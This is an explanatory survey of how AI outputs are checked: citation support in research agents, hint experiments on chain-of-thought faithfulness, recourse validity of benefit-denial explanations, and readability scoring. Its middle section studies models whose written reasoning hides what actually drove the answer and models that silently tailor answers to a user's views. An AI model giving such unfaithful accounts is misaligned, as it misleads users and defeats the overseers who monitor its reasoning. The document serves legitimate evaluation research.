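HalluHard doesn't measure citation recall. Its extractor skips claims without a citation, so the uncited statement about pregnancy in the blood-pressure example would not affect the score.

### Citations lost inside research agents

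Deep research agents search the web at length and write reports with dozens of citations. FACT, a framework for checking whether the cited pages support such reports, gives citation accuracies from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search, according to *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*. STORM, an academic forerunner, reached about 85% for both recall and precision. Its remaining errors were mostly inaccurate paraphrases and connections that the sources didn't make, with few invented sources.

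Some errors arise because an agent consists of several models. Researcher models read the pages and write notes, and an orchestrator turns the notes into a report. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) traces mistakes back through these stages. In one report, the orchestrator paraphrased a note that cited Berkshire Hathaway's 1992 letter to shareholders but dropped the citation. In another, figures on how central banks invest their reserves came from a note that cited one World Bank document, but the report cited a different one.

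A checker given only the report would mark the first claim as uncited and might mark the second as unsupported, though the notes contained the correct source for both. Code could find many such cases by comparing the citations in each note with those in the paragraph based on it. The audit's diagnosis covers only 20 questions, with GPT-5-mini as the judge, so it is better evidence of how citations go wrong than of how often they do.

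*From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) argues that agents should store a link from every key claim to its specific evidence and record how that evidence bears on the claim. An ordinary log records which pages an agent opened but not which page supports which sentence. Under the proposal, agents would also show where sources contradict each other, which no check of a single citation can reveal.

### What still escapes

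A checker can't judge a source it can't open, and many journal articles are behind paywalls. Under HalluHard's legal instructions, the judge marks such a source as unverifiable and doesn't count the claim as a hallucination. This is fair to the model, but it can inflate the score. If 60 of 100 citations support their claims, 20 don't and 20 are behind a paywall, the share of supported citations is 75% when the paywalled ones are excluded and 60% when they are included in the total.

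Often only a paper's abstract is free to read. An abstract may state that a drug reduced pain, while the results section shows that the effect disappeared after a month. A model judge or a person who reads only the abstract will accept "the drug reduces pain". Access to the full text reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. HalluHard's judge reads the passages most similar to the claim, so it may miss a limitation stated in different words twenty pages later.

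A secondary source can pass every step. An encyclopaedia article or the introduction of a later paper can support the sentence by repeating a finding, but the evidence is in the original work, and any mistake made in repeating the finding passes into the new text. Code could flag some of these cases by testing whether the supporting sentence in the cited work has its own citation. Checking for support also doesn't show whether a journal has since retracted the paper, or whether the results of a trial in young men apply to an 80-year-old woman.

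A citation that the model added afterwards to a claim from its memory is the hardest problem to detect, as in the Berlin example. A model can find a suitable source for something it has already written, so a source that can be found and contains the passage is only weak evidence that the model drew on it, though Fan and colleagues treat it as evidence of this. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) cites research by Strauss and colleagues in which models with search gave many answers without fetching a single page. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* describes a case in which the cited page discussed some of a model's points, and takes this as a sign that the model already had information on the subject in its memory.

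If a log of page requests shows that the software never fetched a cited page, and nobody supplied it, the model can't have read the page while writing the answer. Even if the software did fetch the page, the model may have ignored it. Whether the model used the page hardly matters to a reader who only wants to confirm the sentence, since the source supports it either way. It matters more when the evidence is mixed, because a model that settles on an answer before looking for a source can find one study in favour and pass over five against, and every citation will still pass the check.

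## Accounts of a model's own reasoning: text patterns and judges disagree

A citation that a model adds after choosing its answer misleads readers about where the answer came from. A chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer, can mislead in the same way. Developers want to know how often this happens because they hope to catch bad behaviour by reading the reasoning. There is no record of a model's real reasons to check the text against, so researchers plant a reason themselves and check whether the chain of thought mentions it.

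### How a hint experiment works

1. A model answers a multiple-choice question and picks, say, C.
2. The researcher asks the question again with a hint added, such as a note that a Stanford professor believes the answer is B.
3. If the model now picks B, the researcher counts the case as influenced by the hint.
4. A classifier, which can be a program or a model judge, reads the reasoning from the second run and decides whether it acknowledges the hint's role.

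The result is a faithfulness rate:

faithfulness rate = influenced cases that acknowledge the hint / all influenced cases

This is a narrow version of faithfulness to a model's reasoning because it covers only one known influence. An account could pass and still be wrong about everything else.

Step 3 can mislead because a model's answers can vary from run to run. Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, collected questions that two small models got wrong without a hint and right with one. When they ran these questions once more without the hint, the models solved 59% of them, so many of the changed answers may have been due to chance. Hinting at a wrong answer reduces this problem, since a model is less likely to give that answer without the hint. Running each question many times with and without the hint works better. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues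 (2025), in *Thought Branches*, used 100 runs of each kind, as did *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), which puts its hints in the reasoning instead of the question.

### Three classifiers, three rates

*Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) shows how much the result depends on step 4. Young applied three classifiers to the same 10,276 influenced cases from his companion study, *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026). In that study, 12 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) answered 498 questions that included hints towards a wrong answer.

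The first classifier is a program that searches the reasoning for 38 text patterns, such as "professor suggests" or "answer key database", and calls the account faithful if it finds one that fits the hint. The second uses the same patterns but sends every case without a match to a panel of three language models, which decide by majority. The third is a single model, Claude Sonnet 4, which judges all the cases. The panel and Sonnet answer the same question, whether the hint was "load-bearing", meaning that the reasoning depends on it to reach the answer.

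The patterns alone rated 74.4% of the accounts as faithful, the patterns plus panel 82.6%, and Sonnet 69.7%. The last two gave different verdicts on 2,768 cases, or 27%. Their overall rates differ by only 12.9 points because in 722 of those cases Sonnet was the one that rated the account as faithful, which partly offset the cases where the patterns plus panel did.

The disagreement also varied widely with the type of hint. Kappa here compares the patterns plus panel with Sonnet.

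| Hint | Cases | Patterns alone | Patterns plus panel | Sonnet | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A professor believes the answer is B | 2,034 | 96.8% | 97.3% | 53.9% | 0.06 |
| The model chose B in an earlier conversation | 650 | 67.9% | 68.6% | 35.5% | 0.11 |
| A data tag in the question lists B as the answer | 1,531 | 59.8% | 60.4% | 69.9% | 0.36 |
| The automatic grader expects B | 2,829 | 79.8% | 80.6% | 77.7% | 0.42 |
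| A stolen answer key gives B | 3,232 | 87.7% | 88.4% | 79.4% | 0.35 |

For the professor's opinion, the two classifiers agreed on 56.5% of cases, compared with 53.7% expected by chance. The patterns plus panel classified 883 cases as "faithful" that Sonnet classified as "unfaithful", and the reverse happened twice. This disagreement is almost entirely between code and a model judge, because the patterns had already matched 96.8% of the cases and left the panel only about 65 to judge.

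The figures for the patterns alone are inconsistent. The column in the table averages 82% when weighted by the number of cases, but Young's breakdown by model gives the published 74.4%, so it is unclear whether the panel added eight percentage points or less than one. The comparison between the patterns plus panel and Sonnet doesn't depend on the patterns-alone figures, and its counts add up.

### Mentioning a hint and relying on it

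Young attributes the disagreement to the difference between mentioning a hint and relying on it. In a typical case, the model writes that the professor suggested B, analyses the chemistry, and writes that the analysis also leads to B. The code finds "professor suggested" and labels the account faithful. Sonnet treats the chemistry as the stated reason and the professor's suggestion as incidental, so it labels the account unfaithful.

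Young considers both readings defensible, and which one is more useful depends on the purpose. Someone who monitors a model for outside influence mainly needs a warning, and a mention provides one. Someone who wants to know why the model chose B needs more than a mention. The model had picked another answer before it saw the hint, so its claim to have reached B independently is doubtful, but the code accepts it anyway. Sonnet's label, however, groups this account with one that never mentions the professor and so would give a monitor no warning. Three labels (no mention, mention only, stated reliance) would separate these cases.

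The patterns can also miss an acknowledgement that is worded unexpectedly. In one example with a data tag, the model wrote in its reasoning that D best fitted the "expected format". No pattern matched, but Sonnet counted the phrase as a reference to the tag. That is a generous reading, and such readings help explain why Sonnet's rate is higher than the patterns' rate for this hint.

The code is repeatable, but it measures whether the reasoning mentions the hint, which may not be what the researcher wants to know. A researcher can ask a judge whether the reasoning relies on the hint, but the verdict then depends on how the question is worded (the next section has a measured example). Young instructs the judge to answer "no" when the reasoning brings up the hint but then rejects it, doubts it or checks it separately. Without that rule, the judge's verdict would probably have been different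 in many of the 883 cases.

The choice of classifier also changes which models look most honest. Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of the 12 under the patterns plus panel, with 98.9%, but seventh under Sonnet, with 68.3%. Sonnet accepted 96% of Qwen's accounts when the hint concerned the grader but only 24% when it was the professor's opinion. OLMo-3.1-32B rises from ninth to third. One reason may be that the panel received only the first 4,000 characters of each account, while Sonnet received up to 8,000 from the beginning and end. Half of OLMo's accounts are longer than 3,290 tokens, or very roughly 13,000 characters, so neither received a typical one in full.

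Rates from different studies are even harder to compare. Chen and colleagues reported in 2025 that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints 39% of the time. For the same model, Young reported 74.8% with Sonnet as the judge and 94.8% with the text patterns plus the panel. However, his hints were more explicit, and he may have used a later version of the model.

The result also depends on which text the classifier reads. In *Lie to Me*, Young used simple keyword lists to search the reasoning and the final answer separately, and found the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the answers. He suggests that models suppress the acknowledgement in their answers. But he also told the models to give the final answer as a single letter, which left little reason to explain anything there.

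### Comparing judges with people

Young had no human labels, so his study can't show which classifier was more often right. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, labelled 100 influenced cases by hand and compared two judges with their labels. The judges had to decide whether the reasoning clearly stated that the hint influenced the answer. The published percentages imply these counts:

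| | Human labels | gpt-oss-20b | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts said to admit the influence | 16 | 14 | 5 |
| Of these, correct | – | 5 | 4 |
| Precision | – | 36% | 80% |
| Accuracy | – | 80% | 87% |
| Resulting share of unfaithful accounts | 84% | 86% | 95% |

Both judges missed most of the 16 real admissions. A judge that always answered "no" would have been 84% accurate, better than gpt-oss-20b. But gpt-oss-20b came closer to the true share of unfaithful accounts, because its nine false admissions nearly offset the eleven it missed. GPT-4o was more likely to be right when it reported an admission, but it made the models look less faithful than they were. These figures are all rough because the sample had only 16 admissions.

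Low precision can also distort other results. Zaman and Srivastava argue that an account may omit a hint because it is incomplete, and that repeated attempts should then reveal the hint. For one small model and the professor hint, the chance of at least one admission in 16 attempts was close to 90%. But gpt-oss-20b, which judged these attempts, wrongly reported an admission in 9 of the 84 accounts without one. If such errors were independent, it would report at least one false admission 84% of the time in 16 attempts with no real admission. The errors can't be spread that evenly, because the rate hardly rose with repeated attempts for other hints. Even so, false admissions could explain part of the increase for the professor hint.

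More recent judges agree better, though not completely. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, gave 15 models clues to a user's opinions and checked whether the reasoning stated a decision to tailor the answer to those opinions. Two judges, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.6-Luna, applied the same written criteria. Their agreement was 0.75 on AC1, which corrects for chance, like kappa, but is less sensitive to lopsided labels. GPT-5.6-Luna reported more such decisions for every model, and the two judges ranked some models differently. But both judges' labels supported the main finding that models state the decision less often when the clue comes from a tool, such as an email search, than when it is in the user's message. A comparison between two conditions can therefore be sound even when the rates depend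 on the judge.

In one of their examples, an influence is visible in the reasoning but not acknowledged. A user asks for arguments to raise at a public meeting on resettling Afghan refugees, and a tool returns some of the user's earlier messages, which are sympathetic to refugees. The model's reasoning contains a plan for "balanced" talking points and never mentions the messages, but the answer argues for one side. The judge found no acknowledgement of the messages, though the plan includes evidence from Cleveland, a city that appears in the messages but not in the question.

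### What an intervention can add

Human labels can establish what is disclosed in the reasoning, but not what caused the answer. An intervention tests the cause by changing the hint or the reasoning and measuring the effect on the answer.

Zaman and Srivastava separate two routes by which a hint can act. It can affect the answer directly, or it can change the reasoning, which then changes the answer. If B is the hinted answer and P its probability, then

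direct effect = P(hint, original reasoning) − P(no hint, original reasoning)

indirect effect = P(no hint, hinted reasoning) − P(no hint, original reasoning)

Suppose B has a probability of 10% without the hint. Adding the hint but keeping the original reasoning raises it to 30%, a direct effect of 20 points. Leaving out the hint but using the reasoning the model wrote when it had the hint raises it from 10% to 50%, an indirect effect of 40 points.

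For the professor hint, they found an indirect effect for all three small models on all three sets of questions, so the reasoning affected the answer even though it never mentioned the hint. When a data tag gave the answer, the direct effect was usually larger, which is consistent with a model taking the answer from the tag and justifying it afterwards. In one such case, the question was what kind of electrical path a computer needs. The model correctly chose "closed" without the hint, but with it reasoned that the path must be unobstructed and therefore "open".

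Macar and colleagues used a similar transplant to find out where in the reasoning the influence occurs. They took 40 accounts that ended in the professor's answer without mentioning the professor, cut each one off after every sentence, and had the model continue 100 times from each point without the hint. The share of hinted answers usually rose gradually, with no single decisive sentence. The hint seems to have biased many small steps. For example, the word "Wait", which models often write when they reconsider, appeared 30% less often in hinted reasoning. A judge looking for one false step could easily miss this kind of influence.

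An intervention can show that the hint influenced the answer through the reasoning, but that doesn't make the account candid. A reader of the passage about the unobstructed path still can't tell that a tag supplied the answer. The test also requires knowing the hint in advance and running the model many extra times, so it is better suited to calibrating a classifier on a sample than to checking every account.

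Some interventions on a model's reasoning give misleading results. Macar and colleagues found that sentences written by hand and inserted into the reasoning had small, unstable effects, while sentences the model had produced at that point had much larger ones. Angdembay and colleagues tested a common score that deletes one step at a time and treats the reasoning as faithful if the answer changes. Compared with human labels, the score had an AUC of 0.35, worse than guessing, while a GPT-4o-mini judge reached 0.78. They think this is because a model that really solved a problem can recover from a missing step, so its answer stays the same and the score treats its reasoning as unfaithful. The human labellers may have been swayed by whether the answer was right, since 69% of the accounts they called unfaithful ended in a wrong answer. But the score also did worse than guessing on accounts that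 the researchers had labelled using a hint experiment instead of human annotators.

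## Explanations of a denied application: true reasons that do not help

Researchers have to plant a reason in a model to know any of its real reasons. But when an agency decides by written rules, anyone can work out the reasons from the rules. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) describes a made-up family applying for public housing in the United States. The family's assets are above the limit, and it also owns a home it could live in. Under the federal rules, either fact is enough for a denial. Given the rules and the application, Google's Gemma-4-12B explained that the family's assets exceed the $100,000 limit and cited the right paragraph of the regulations.

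The explanation is true, and the citation supports it. But if the family brings its assets under the limit and applies again, it will be denied again because of the home. Checking whether an explanation is consistent with the law doesn't catch this. For example, *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025) uses a solver to find where explanations of benefit decisions conflict with the law, and this explanation doesn't.

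### Recourse validity

Arunkumar calls the missing property recourse validity. An explanation is recourse-valid if some change to the facts it cites, with all other facts unchanged, would turn the denial into an approval. The request must also stay the same, so a student switching to another kind of grant doesn't count.

Code can compute this exactly because the rules are a program that takes a list of facts and returns "allow" or "deny". As with narratives about predictions, an extractor first lists the facts that the explanation gives as reasons. Code can then try every combination of values for those facts, hold the rest fixed and run the rules each time. For the housing family, the results are:

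| Facts cited | Best result the family can get |
|---|---|
| Assets | Denied because of the home |
| Home | Denied because of the assets |
| Assets and home | Allowed |

Arunkumar's version of the housing rules uses ten facts with a few possible values each. That makes only 2,304 possible applications, so a computer can easily test them all.

### When one reason is enough

The rules also show in advance which explanations will fail. Here, a reason is a minimal set of facts that guarantees a denial whatever the other facts are. *Procedure without Judgment* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) finds one by starting with all the facts and trying to remove each in turn, keeping a fact only if the denial would no longer be certain without it. With ten facts, this takes ten checks. The housing family has two reasons, each a single fact.

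An explanation is recourse-valid exactly when it cites at least one changeable fact from every reason. If it misses a reason, the applicant will leave all the facts in that reason unchanged, and those facts will force another denial. If it cites a changeable fact from every reason, the unchanged facts don't contain a complete reason and can't force a denial, so some combination of values for the cited facts must lead to approval.

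Citing one complete reason for a denial is enough only if that reason shares a fact with every other reason. Suppose a benefit excludes students who have no exemption and students who have a high income. A student with a high income and no exemption is denied for two reasons, and both include the fact that the applicant is a student.

| Facts cited | Contains a complete reason? | Recourse-valid? |
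|---|---|---|
| Student, no exemption | Yes | Yes, if the applicant stops being a student |
| No exemption | No | No, because the high income still leads to a denial |
| No exemption, high income | No | Yes, if the applicant changes both |

The last explanation is recourse-valid even though it contains neither reason in full, so recourse doesn't require a complete reason. The housing case shows that a complete reason doesn't guarantee recourse either.

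Tests that change one fact at a time also mislead when a decision has several independent reasons. *Necessary or Sufficient?* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a cited factor is necessary (changing it changes the decision) and whether it is sufficient (keeping it while removing other information preserves the decision). In the housing case, the assets and the home are each sufficient for the denial, but neither is necessary, so a test of necessity alone would suggest that neither mattered.

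### Seven sets of rules and 20 models

Arunkumar turned seven sets of existing rules into programs. Four control access to computer systems, such as who may edit a shared document. The other three set eligibility for food assistance, public housing and student aid in the United States. For each set, Arunkumar drew 30 denials with several reasons and 30 with one, for a total of 420.

Twenty models, from small open ones to Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, wrote 141,750 explanations. The standard prompt included the application, the decision, usually all the rules, and instructions to write two to four sentences for an audit log. The small models explained all 420 denials, while the larger ones explained only the 210 with several reasons.

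In six of the seven sets of rules, at least 95% of the denials with several reasons include no reason that gives recourse on its own. The exception is a set of rules for a code-hosting site, where the reasons share a fact about the user's role.

Depending on the model, 74% to 97% of explanations of the 210 denials cited a real reason, but 23% to 99% were recourse-valid. The gap was largest for Gemma-3-12B, where 88% of explanations cited a real reason and 23% were recourse-valid.

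Arunkumar used AUC (also called AUROC), where 0.5 is no better than guessing, to measure how well correctness separates recourse-valid explanations from the others. For the 11 small models, AUC was 0.93 when one reason applied but only 0.49 when several did. For the code-hosting site, where the reasons share a fact, it was 0.78, as expected from the argument about shared facts.

Counting the cited facts worked better than checking whether they were correct. Across all 20 models, the count had an AUC of 0.75 on the denials with several reasons. Of the 17,859 explanations that contained at least one complete reason, 37% gave no recourse.

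### Changing the judge's question

Arunkumar then gave three model judges the rules, the case and 2,800 of the explanations. The judges rated three things from 1 to 5: whether the reasons were true, whether changing exactly the facts cited would lead to approval, and how good the explanation was overall. The AUC columns show how well each rating separated recourse-valid explanations from the others.

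| Judge | Rated 4 or 5 for correctness | AUC, correctness | AUC, outcome | AUC, overall quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 84% | 0.62 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 87% | 0.57 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 89% | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.84 |

A judge that approves the housing explanation as correct is right, because the assets really are over the limit. The outcome question requires the judge to reapply the rules to the changed facts. GPT-6 Luna did this almost as well as code, but Qwen3.8-27B did it poorly. A developer would need to compare a judge with the exact check on a sample before relying on the judge.

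The quality ratings were nearly as accurate, but some of that accuracy came from the question asked just before. When GPT-6 Luna answered each question separately for 700 of the explanations, its AUC for quality fell from 0.94 to 0.89, while its AUC for the outcome stayed at about 0.97.

Rewording a question can also change a judge's verdict. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two equivalent prompts led to different majority verdicts in 5 of 20 cases. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) found that rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks, even after allowing for how often the same judge gives different verdicts on an identical prompt.

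A model judge can give stable verdicts and still miss changes that should alter them. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence. The judges kept the same verdict after 94.5% of harmless edits, but changed it after only 31.9% of the edits that should have changed it.

Asking a judge a more demanding question doesn't always help. *RGDT-Bench* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied answers that apply written rules to a case. On average, 40.2% of the correct answers had incomplete or inconsistent grounds. For example, a model might correctly reject an insurance claim that the policy doesn't cover, but give a missed deadline as the reason even though the claimant had a valid waiver. The best of 18 evaluators had an AUC of only 0.57 at spotting incomplete grounds among correct answers, even though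 the judges' instructions spelled out what a complete justification needs.

One possible explanation is that a judge of completeness has to work out everything the answer should have included, like a judge looking for omissions in a summary, while a judge answering the outcome question is given definite changes to test. The comparison is only suggestive because the two studies used different tasks and mostly different judges. Completeness and recourse also differ, and 23% of the recourse-valid explanations in Arunkumar's study were incomplete.

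### Stronger models, reasoning and longer lists

The number of reasons made a large difference to the average share of recourse-valid explanations, shown in the table. The reasoning column covers four open models that reasoned at length before answering, and the last column covers five commercial models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

| Reasons for the denial | Small models | Small models asked for every rule | Open models with reasoning | Commercial models |
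|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 59% | 90% | 97% | 99% |
| 3 | 33% | 71% | 92% | 98% |
| 4 or more | 12% | 43% | 76% | 84% |

Across the 210 denials, the commercial models gave recourse in 92% to 99% of their explanations, and the small models in 23% to 70%. With reasoning, the four open models' rates rose from 40–77% to 89–99%. But when a denial had four or more reasons, the applicant had to change 4.5 facts on average, and even the commercial models left out something essential in about one in six explanations.

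Adding the sentence "Name every rule or missing permission that causes the denial, not only one" to the prompt raised recourse validity by 14 to 61 percentage points for the 14 open models that had started below 90%. The commercial models had less room to improve and gained at most 5 points. With the added sentence, the small models cited 4.6 facts on average instead of 3.3, and for most of these models a larger share of the cited facts was irrelevant to the denial.

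A similar request in *RGDT-Bench* reduced the share of incomplete justifications by only one or two points. That benchmark's standard is stricter because a justification must cover every required condition, even if one of them already settles the decision.

Asking for exactly what the applicant would need to change didn't help. In three small models, recourse validity changed by −6 to +2 points, perhaps because the models still picked one reason and explained how to fix it.

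Computing every reason with code and putting the list in the prompt worked best. The same three models then gave recourse in 95% of explanations on average. An agency that has its rules in a program can do this, and it's safer than asking a model to find the reasons. When Arunkumar and colleagues let Claude Haiku 4.5 query a different set of rules up to 30 times per case, it found an exact minimal reason in 58% of cases, while the ten-check procedure always finds one.

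### Whether the advice works as written

Recourse validity is a lenient measure because it counts any successful change to the cited facts, even one that the explanation never suggests. "You own a home" would count as citing the second housing reason. *Restriction on assistance to families based on assets*, on the US government's online regulations site (eCFR), exempts a family from the ban on owning a home if it is offering the home for sale, but a family told only that its home is a problem may not realise this.

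Arunkumar therefore also tested whether following the advice exactly would lead to approval. An extractor listed each concrete change that an explanation proposed, and code made only those changes and ran the rules again. When three small models had to explain what to change, 81% to 86% of their explanations proposed something usable, but only 17% to 21% led to approval. About 60% of the recourse-valid explanations led to approval, compared with at most 2% of the others.

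The advice also often failed when 13 models wrote directly to the applicant with no length limit. Depending on the model, it worked as written in 8% to 56% of explanations, while 37% to 95% were recourse-valid.

Nobody has tested these explanations on people. Arunkumar had six language models play the applicant. When the explanation gave only one of several reasons for the denial, the models chose facts that covered every reason in 1% to 4% of trials. When it gave all the reasons, they did so in 11% to 96% of trials.

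*Quality Without Usefulness* also used models as readers and found that the kind of explanation that judges rate highly didn't improve their accuracy on any of five tasks about energy forecasts. When estimating how far off a forecast was, the readers were right 41.7% of the time with the data alone and 39.2% with an explanation added.

### Limits of the exact check

The check is exact only for the facts the extractor supplies. Arunkumar compared the extractor with one human labeller on 200 explanations, and their labels led to the same recourse verdict for 95%. Eight explanations were valid only under the extractor's labels and one only under the human's, so most of the differences made the models look better. Nobody checked the extraction of proposed changes by hand.

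The programs also simplify the rules. The one for food assistance covers only people who live alone. The real housing rule has exceptions for some jointly owned homes and for victims of domestic violence, and a home doesn't count if it is too small for the family. Local housing agencies can also choose not to enforce the limits when they review families who already receive help. The program for housing reduces these details to a few categories, so its verdict could be wrong for a real family.

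An explanation can't lose recourse validity by citing more facts, so a model could score well by listing the whole application. Arunkumar therefore also reports precision, the share of cited facts that belong to some reason. Arunkumar also replaced each model's choice of facts with the same number drawn at random from those that belonged to some reason. All 11 small models did worse than the random draws, probably because they tended to cite several facts from the same reason.

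In its guidance on credit denials, the CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator, advises that giving more than four reasons "is not likely to be helpful to the applicant". But if five separate rules each forbid approval, an applicant whose notice follows this advice could address every listed reason and still be denied. Arunkumar suggests that an explanation of a benefit denial should name every reason or at least say that there are others.

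Applicants can't change some facts, such as citizenship or a past conviction. When the code also holds these fixed, 45% of the food-assistance denials with several reasons and 86% of the public-housing ones become irreversible. These shares count every possible combination of facts equally, so they don't describe real applicants. When a denial is irreversible, it is most useful to tell the applicant that nothing they can change will help, but Arunkumar didn't measure whether models do so.

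## Clarity: what readability formulas and model judges measure

An explanation can name every reason for a denial and still be useless to an applicant who can't understand it. Code can compute readability formulas, which score a text on a few features that often go with clarity, such as short words and short sentences. These scores take little compute and are exactly repeatable, but they miss most of what makes a text clear. Model judges' ratings come closer to readers' opinions, but those opinions are an uncertain guide to what readers understand.

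### The Flesch formula

Rudolf Flesch published the best-known formula, Flesch reading ease, in the 1940s:

score = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words / sentences) − 84.6 × (syllables / words)

A higher score means an easier text. A passage with 100 words, 5 sentences and 150 syllables has 20 words per sentence and 1.5 syllables per word, so its score is 206.835 − 20.3 − 126.9, or about 60. On the usual scale, that is near the later years of US high school.

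Some laws rely on the formula. Florida Statutes' *Readable language in insurance policies* (2023) requires most policies to score at least 45, although the regulator can approve a lower score. The law counts words ending in a semicolon as a sentence. An insurer who replaced five commas in the 100-word passage with semicolons would therefore double the number of sentences and raise the score to almost 70. (The law also tells insurers to avoid obscure words and long constructions, so the score isn't the only test.)

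The formula uses only three counts, so word order doesn't affect the score. "Nobody may cancel this policy without notice" scores the same as "Notice this may without policy cancel nobody". A rearranged sentence can also be readable but wrong. "The insurer must notify the customer" and "The customer must notify the insurer" have the same score but put the duty on different parties.

### What the counts leave out

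Word length is a poor guide to whether readers know a word. UXmatters' *Readability Formulas: 7 Reasons to Avoid Them and What to Do Instead* (2019) compares "I wave my hand" with "I waive my rights". Most formulas score the two sentences equally, but the Dale–Chall formula gives the first a better score because it checks words against a list of familiar ones.

Unexplained abbreviations can improve a readability score. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cachola, Khashabi and Dredze, 2025) describes a medical abstract full of short terms such as "GCDC" and "SPE". The Flesch–Kincaid formula, which converts sentence and word length into a US school grade, rated the abstract at tenth grade and a children's summary about wind power at college-graduate level, probably because the summary used words such as "harvesting" and "electricity". The abstract spells out GCDC as glycochenodeoxycholic acid, but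 that is little help to readers who don't know what the acid does.

Shorter sentences can also hide how ideas are connected. *Why Readability Formulas Fail* (Bruce, Rubin and Starr, 1981) gives an example from a school text about a burned tree that "will heal its own wounds by growing new bark over the burned part". An editor working to a formula split this into two sentences, one saying that the tree will heal its wounds and the other that "It will grow new bark". The change raises the Flesch score of the whole passage from about 77 to 92, but readers now have to infer that the tree heals by growing new bark.

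Clarity also depends on the reader. A passage in a dialect is easier for people who speak that dialect, and an information sheet about high blood pressure is clearer to a patient who has time to ask a doctor questions. In *Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Clinical Summaries Through a Dual-Perspective Framework*, families found model-written medical summaries readable even though their Flesch–Kincaid grade was above the sixth to eighth grade the prompt requested.

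Readability formulas can fail badly at predicting how understandable readers find a text. Bruce and colleagues cite a 1957 experiment in which 171 naval cadets rated how understandable nine sets of test instructions were. The ratings had a correlation of −0.65 with the Flesch scores, so the cadets tended to give higher ratings to instructions that were harder by the formula.

### How a model judge rates clarity

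A judge needs a rubric, a written description of what to look for and how to score it. Cachola and colleagues asked the judge to rate text from 1 to 5, where 1 means the text requires expert background knowledge and 5 means the general population could read it. They told the judge to assume an adult reader, use no readability formula, and give a score followed by a reason. Because the score comes first, the reason may be a justification added afterwards, like those in the hint experiments.

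The rubric has to specify the reader, but the judge may still not rate the text for that reader. *German4All* (2025), a collection of German texts rewritten at different levels of difficulty, used a judge to check whether each version's complexity suited its audience. The judge seemed to rate the text's absolute complexity instead.

A scale lets a developer compare texts that the judge scored at different times, but the scores tend to bunch together. In *Readability Reconsidered* (Belem, Glenn and colleagues, 2025), a judge scored school science texts from 0 to 100, and 81% of the scores were one of three values.

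Alternatively, the judge can read two texts and pick the clearer one, which is called a pairwise comparison. This avoids bunching, but the judge may favor a text because of its position. To correct for this, the developer can ask twice, swapping the order the second time. Suppose a judge picks text A 70% of the time when A comes first and 50% when it comes second. The average, 60%, is a fairer estimate of the preference for A, and the 20-point gap is due to position. If the judge picks a different winner in each order for a single pair, the developer can record a tie.

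When a judge compares more than two texts, developers can shuffle their order. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* gave each judge six summaries at once, in a new random order for every document and with the system names hidden. The judge scored each summary from 1 to 5 on four criteria and also ranked all six. Averaging over several runs or judges reduces random variation, but not systematic error.

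### How closely judges agree with people

Cachola and colleagues compared readability formulas and model judges with human ratings of reading ease for 60 summaries of scientific papers. A correlation of 1 would mean the scores rise and fall exactly in line with the human ratings, and a correlation of 0 would mean there is no such relation.

| Method | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
| Flesch–Kincaid grade | 0.16 |
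| Flesch reading ease | 0.29 |
| Dale–Chall | 0.37 |
| Llama 3.1 8B as judge | 0.45 |
| Mistral 7B as judge | 0.52 |
| Llama 3.3 70B as judge | 0.56 |

Every judge did better than every formula. Flesch–Kincaid, the formula researchers in this field use most, did worse than most of the others. But with only 60 summaries, a measured correlation of 0.56 is compatible with a true correlation between about 0.36 and 0.71. The judges' figures also come from the best of three prompts, which probably makes them slightly too high.

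Belem and colleagues tested more texts and used Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs a method orders correctly minus the share it orders incorrectly, adjusted for ties. The table compares the best formula or simple count on each dataset with the best of three prompts for the same Llama 3.3 70B judge.

| Texts | What the labels record | Best formula or count | Best judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 summaries of scientific papers | The level the writer aimed at | 0.37 | 0.61 |
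| 1,000 literary and factual excerpts | Readers' comparisons of pairs | 0.40 | 0.59 |
| 897 explanations by GPT-4 | School level chosen by readers | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 117 explanations collected by hand | School level | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| 2,295 school science texts | School grade | 0.48 | 0.61 |

The judge did better in every comparison, but only slightly better on model-written explanations, which most need checking. Some of the labels also record the intended audience, not whether anyone in that audience found the text clear. The prompt changed what the judge measured. With one prompt, it gave lower scores to texts that contained numbers and names such as "The Barber of Seville". With another, its scores depended more on scientific terms and equations.

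A model judge can't be expected to match human ratings closely when the human raters disagree with each other. In *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025), three trained raters scored each of 5,364 model answers on six qualities, including conciseness and whether the reasoning had a clear flow. All three gave the same score 81% of the time, but Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement much as kappa does, averaged only 0.28. Model judges agreed more with the raters on the qualities where the raters agreed more with each other.

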